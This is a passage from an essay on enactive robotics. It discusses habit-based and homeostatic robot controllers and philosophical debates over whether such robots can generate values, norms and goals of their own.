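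Egbert and Barandiaran first trained the model. For 100 time units, other controllers drove a robot straight towards a light, towards it with a wiggle, or away from it. When the nodes took over, the robot kept moving as it had been driven, including the wiggle. The behaviour lasted longer than unvisited nodes would have taken to fade, because the robot renewed the nodes by behaving that way.

In a further experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They scattered 5,000 nodes along random walks through the space and released the robot from a series of random positions. It settled into repeating patterns, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one, it circled the light along a square with rounded corners. These patterns kept this robot near the light, but robots that started with other random nodes sometimes developed habits that kept them away from it. For Di Paolo's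 earlier robots, driving away from the lamp was a failure by definition. Here both outcomes counted equally as habits, and the only requirement was that a habit led to its own repetition. Some patterns met this requirement only for a while. One robot turned in tight loops that crept towards the light until it reached sensor readings at which other nodes determined its movement.

Egbert and Barandiaran still wrote the rules by which nodes form, strengthen and fade, and chose the robot's body and surroundings. The random nodes stood in for the reflexes or parental help that might get an animal's habits started. Most importantly, they decided that repetition should strengthen behaviour, and left open only which behaviour the robot would repeat. The robot has no battery to run down, so a bad habit has no consequences for it. They had not yet explored how well a habit can adapt to survive when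 its surroundings change.

The body further limits which habits form. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) reports that robots with this kind of controller each developed several habits, and that habits formed with vision resembled one another more than they resembled habits formed with hearing. A related controller in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) links several similar maps and reinforces behaviour when it leads to conditions in which the next map can perform its function. A robot with this controller learned to tell objects apart without an external score, but its designers had supplied the network of maps in advance.

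## Do these robots generate values of their own?

Di Paolo begins his case for habits by rejecting two easy ways of giving a robot values, the first of which is feedback. A robot that steers towards a lamp and corrects its errors has a goal in some sense, but someone can reverse that goal without making the robot worse off, as the example of the robot with crossed wires showed.

The other is a value module, a part of the controller that responds when something good happens, such as contact with a lamp, by sending a signal that strengthens the connections that were active just before. A robot with such a module can learn things its designer never foresaw. But whatever the module responds to counts as good, and if the designer had connected it to darkness, the robot would have learned to seek darkness just as well. Di Paolo and Iizuka object that the module merely replaces the human controller,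 the same fault they see in the oscillator that set which shapes an agent should catch.

Evolution gave animals reward circuits too, so the objection can't simply be that the robot has one. But an animal's circuit can be wrong, because an animal that found gravel rewarding would starve. Nothing about the robot would make it a mistake to find darkness rewarding.

### From survival to habits

Living things have this standard of error because they must keep themselves alive. Di Paolo and Iizuka hold that a system that cannot regenerate its own constitution can follow only the laws in its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". If survival fixed all of an animal's norms, a robot would need a metabolism before anything could matter to it.

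Di Paolo thinks the need to survive leaves many of an agent's norms undetermined. One of his examples comes from Kohler's goggle experiments at Innsbruck. People wore goggles whose lenses were blue on one side and yellow on the other, so the world turned blue when they looked one way and yellow when they looked the other. In time the tints faded. When the wearers took the goggles off, they saw the opposite tints, which again depended on where they looked. A person can eat, sleep and cross the road with a blue tinge on one side, so the threat of death does not explain why the nervous system made this correction. One could reply that evolution built a general mechanism for keeping colours steady because it helped our ancestors survive. Di Paolo can accept that, because he claims that metabolism makes such norms possible without determining what they are.

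On Di Paolo's reading, the wearers' nervous systems conserved a way of seeing. Exercising any habit maintains the bodily and neural conditions that produce it, and without exercise the habit fades. A habit therefore has its own conditions of viability, much as a bacterium does, and Di Paolo asks whether habits might count as autonomous identities beyond that of the organism. If they do, a robot would need only a way of life to conserve in order to generate its own values.

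This gives a new interpretation of the robots that recovered from swapped sensors. In a successful robot, approaching lights preserves the connections that produce the approach, and those connections start to change when the behaviour fails. The battery robot's mapping depends on its behaviour in the same way.

Di Paolo accepts two awkward consequences. First, habits such as smoking can work against survival, so a value that arises from habit may be bad for the body that has it. Second, a truly autonomous robot might have to be persuaded to take on a task, since its designer could no longer simply set its goals.

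The step from persistence to value is weak. Di Paolo objects that self-production alone gives only an all-or-nothing norm, and the same objection should apply to habits. A habit that merely lasts until it stops has no better or worse moments along the way. The robots of 2000 go slightly further, because their connections change when a neuron's activity leaves its range, but the change depends only on the current level of activity, not on the direction in which it is changing.

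### What enactivists took from the robots

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this line of thought into design principles. They asked how features of the world could be significant for an artificial system itself as well as for the people watching it. They argued that this requires a closed loop between sensing and moving, but that the loop is not enough, and that it also requires autonomy and adaptivity.

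De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009) set out the resulting principles in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*. An artificial agent must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description, and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. It must also be able to generate its own sensorimotor identity, meaning its characteristic way of sensing and moving. Both identity requirements have a weaker version, in which the agent need only be able to change an identity. De Loor and colleagues link Di Paolo's robots to the weaker sensorimotor requirement and to the viability principle. This classification seems right, but it is a large concession, because the original question was where the identity came from.

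In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) claim that self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving can ground an artificial agent's values, norms and goals in much the way that biological autonomy does for living things. Engineers have found it hard to build agents that physically produce themselves, and the paper credits Di Paolo with first proposing the alternative of building agents that acquire these patterns.

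Kiverstein and colleagues describe these patterns mathematically using the free energy principle, a theory on which organisms stay within their expected states by minimising a quantity called free energy. The same mathematics also fits a pair of swinging pendulums, so they count only systems that choose actions based on expected future free energy as interesting cases. They acknowledge that much of the modelling remains to be done.

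Di Paolo claimed less for the robots than this. He offered the inversion experiments as a proof of concept, and he and Iizuka distinguished sharply between a model of autonomy and an instance of it. An instance must actually be autonomous, whereas a model can leave out most of what matters about its subject and still be useful, for example by exposing a mistaken assumption. A model may be most instructive where it fails to capture its subject.

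Di Paolo and Iizuka ask whether their preference robot is an autonomous system and answer "Not yet". The designers had supplied its goals, and its internal condition was tied to the lights much more loosely than an animal's metabolism is tied to its search for food. Most of the robot was also not precarious, since its body, sensors and pattern of wiring would have lasted whatever it did.

They also leave open whether higher levels of identity can exist without "grounding in physical self-construction". This is a significant concession, because the argument from habits fails if they cannot. Even a robot with excellent habits would then need something like a metabolism to generate its own values.

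They do not think any of this makes artificial autonomy a contradiction in terms. The designer would have to set up conditions in which an identity can form, and that may take more design than usual. Their example is a robot that Tuci, Quinn and Harvey evolved to find a target it could not see from a distance. A light stood beside the target in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so a robot that checked the light could learn which case it was in. When robots were scored only on finding the target, they evolved a fixed strategy, such as always going left, which worked half the time. Robots that learned evolved only after the experimenters gave extra credit in the early generations for approaching the light.

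### A robot with nothing to lose

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object that homeostasis in the earlier robots was imposed from outside. The designers chose arbitrary values for the system to keep in range and called them homeostatic. These internal values did not have to depend on external conditions, and the robot's actions had no consequences for its own operation. At worst, a fitness function removed the robot from the population, which the robot had no way of registering.

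The point about the missing link is fair, and Di Paolo had made it himself when he explained why half of his robots failed to recover. To supply the link, Man and colleagues used a network whose ability to learn depends on what it classifies. The network sorts images of handwritten digits, and its vulnerable variable is its learning rate, which sets how far its connections change after each error. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network names a digit and either "ingests" or rejects it. To decide, it trains one copy of itself on recent images at the current rate and another at the altered rate, and adopts the altered rate if that copy is more accurate. If the rate starts at 0.005, the network tests a rate of 0.0055 when it reads an image as an 8, and 0.0045 when it reads one as a 2.

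Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every 0 might now be labeled 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did best. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, and stayed close behind up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. It had raised its learning rate in response to the swaps, but was slow to lower it once conditions were stable again.

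This is a clear advantage over a fixed learning rate. But Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that also adjust the rate during learning, so it is harder to tell how much the homeostatic design contributed.

It is also doubtful that the network is vulnerable in a way that Di Paolo's robots were not. A 7 speeds up learning only because the designers decided that it should, and they also wrote the rule that the more accurate copy wins. In the pseudocode that Man and colleagues published, the change in rate depends on how the network classifies the digit, whether or not it is right. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, the rate goes up, as it did in the trial just run on its copy. A misreading can make the network test the less useful direction, but it can't harm the network the way a mistaken meal can poison an animal.

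Man and colleagues criticized the neural robots, and much of their criticism does not apply to the battery robot. Its internal variable does depend on the world, because only light can charge the battery, and no fitness function is involved. It is less clear whether the robot is vulnerable. After its battery level left the limits, the robot kept moving and trying new mappings, so its body was in no danger. But it lost the mapping it had been using, through its own failure to reach lights. That is the right kind of loss for someone who thinks that a way of life is what is at stake.

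Still, Di Paolo chose the limits and wrote the rule that crossing them scrambles the mapping, just as Man and colleagues chose the effects of the digits. A bacterium needs no such rule, because its reactions stop when the sugar they depend on runs out.

### Whether experience leaves a mark

De Loor and colleagues make a different objection, that the robot learns nothing when its sensors are inverted. They argue that if someone put the sensors back, the network should in theory return to its initial state, and the experiment could be repeated indefinitely with no major change except perhaps in recovery time. In an enactive account, an organism and its surroundings change each other irreversibly, as walkers do when they tread a path into the ground. De Loor and colleagues therefore propose, as a further design principle, that an agent should regulate its interactions with an environment that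 it modifies, and that some of those modifications should be permanent.

The idea that the robot's past leaves no trace is partly wrong as a prediction about these robots. The battery robot searches at random, so after a second swap it would probably arrive at a different mapping from the one it started with. De Loor and colleagues themselves report that the neural robots took longer to recover the more time they had spent with their sensors in the original places.

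The best counterexample is the battery robot whose sensors Di Paolo swapped with every new light. It ended with a mapping that worked in both arrangements, so further swaps no longer disrupted it. Experience had changed what it could cope with, which is close to what De Loor and colleagues say is missing. However, a long enough period in the dark would have restarted the random search and erased the mapping. The robot also had no effect on its surroundings, since the lamps appeared and disappeared whatever it did. That part of the objection stands, and it also applies to the habit robots of 2014, which altered their own controllers but not their surroundings.

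It is less obvious that values require irreversibility. A burning candle permanently changes itself and the air around it, but nobody thinks this gives it values.

### Circles and candle flames

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, also use a candle as their main example, in a more radical objection. They deny that dynamics of this kind justify talk of purposes at all, even for bacteria. They write about enactivism in general and do not discuss the robots, but if they are right, a robot could copy a bacterium's organisation perfectly without gaining any values from it.

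One argument starts from the closed loop that enactivists emphasise, in which an organism's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes how it moves. Unlike an arrow, a circle has no beginning, end or direction. If sensing and moving form a circle, the part that runs through the environment is one link among others, and nothing in the loop directs the other links at it. Observers see the organism as directed at its surroundings because they are in those surroundings themselves.

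Enactivists add that an organism interacts with some features of the world and ignores others, which is how sugar becomes food for a bacterium. Villalobos and Ward answer that a flame is selective too. It depends on oxygen and does not react with argon, yet no one thinks it seeks or values oxygen. Circularity and selectivity may together produce a purpose that neither produces alone, but Villalobos and Ward think enactivists need to explain how. They allow that some other argument might justify talk of purposes.

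Adaptivity is the obvious candidate, but Villalobos and Ward mention it only to set it aside. When air runs short, a flame dims and goes out without doing anything in response to its own decline. A bacterium changes how it swims when conditions worsen, and the successful inversion robots change their connections when their steering fails. Adaptivity therefore gives the enactivist a principled way to distinguish the bacterium from the candle, and it somewhat surprisingly groups the robots with the bacterium.

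In *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands extended the dispute to adaptivity itself. To be adaptive in the enactive sense, an organism must evaluate its own condition. If it does so by changing its structure on meaningful grounds, something must evaluate that change too, and so on endlessly. Using a separate evaluator leads to the same regress. They ask whether there is still any reason to speak of a mind if a blind mechanism can do the evaluating.

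When a neuron in one of the homeostatic robots goes out of range, its connections change until it is back in range. As in Ashby's machine, nothing evaluates these changes, so there is no regress of evaluators. An enactivist can say that evaluation in a bacterium is also entirely mechanical, and that it counts as evaluation because the bacterium's existence depends on the outcome. A critic will say that the mechanism explains everything the bacterium does and the word "evaluation" adds nothing. Studying the robots can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about how the robots work.

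### Norms in a web of habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a 2025 preprint, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain what talk of purposes adds. Barandiaran co-built the 2014 habit model, yet he and Rama grant a single habit only a basic kind of norm, which it has because it reinforces itself. One habit on its own, they write, "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". They argue that an identity appears only when many habits depend on one another, so that exercising one can help or harm the rest.

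This helps to account for error, which is difficult if a goal is defined as an attractor, the state towards which a system tends. On that definition, no system could fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the ultimate goal of every animal would be death. The 2014 robots illustrate the problem, since no habit they settled into could count as a mistake.

Barandiaran and Rama place error in the relations between activities. Reaching for a fridge door, for example, depends on the legs carrying one's weight and the hand opening in time. If one of these fails, the others lose something they relied on, and the failure can spread to the larger activity that the reaching served. On their account, purposive behaviour takes shape in relation to a goal, compensates for disturbances, and finds another route when something blocks the first. The agent must also respond to the outcome,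 by moving on to something else when it succeeds and by adjusting, trying another method or giving up the goal when it fails. They say that machines typically lack this last part, since failing to do what the designer wanted has no consequences for the machine.

Barandiaran and Rama's worked example is the A-not-B error, in which infants reach for a toy in its old hiding place. Earlier reaches bias the infant's movements towards the old place, while the memory of the toy biases them towards the new one, so infants may look one way and reach the other. This lack of coordination makes the reach an error without reference to any outside standard. The evidence about what infants do after failing is weaker. Barandiaran and Rama claim that some immediately search in the right place, but they rely on what experimenters have told them and say they are surprised that so little has been published on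 it.

The account partly answers Villalobos and Ward. A dammed river may flow downhill by another route, so it meets some of the conditions, but nothing else in the river depends on its reaching the sea. Barandiaran and Rama also argue that explaining behaviour by its goal still works when the means change, because the goal stays the same, whereas a purely mechanical explanation would have to start again. The inversion robots are a fair example. From a robot's original wiring alone, we would expect it to keep driving away from lights after the swap. If we thought of it as a light-seeker, we would expect it to start approaching them again, and about half of the robots did. That is a good reason to describe the robot as having a goal, but it doesn't settle whether the goal is the robot's own.

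The robots meet Barandiaran and Rama's conditions better when they fail than when they succeed. When an inversion robot stops reaching lights, its connections change until it reaches them another way. Once it reaches a light, however, it has nothing else to do. Di Paolo and Iizuka made this criticism too, comparing evolved robots to moths that hang around a flame. The preference robot has two goals, but neither serves the other, and failing to reach light A doesn't damage its way of reaching light B.

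The 2022 controller, with its linked maps, comes closest to a web. One of its activities depends on another and loses what it needs when the other fails. This is the dependence that Barandiaran and Rama look for, but the designers supplied the links, so it did not arise from anything the robot did.
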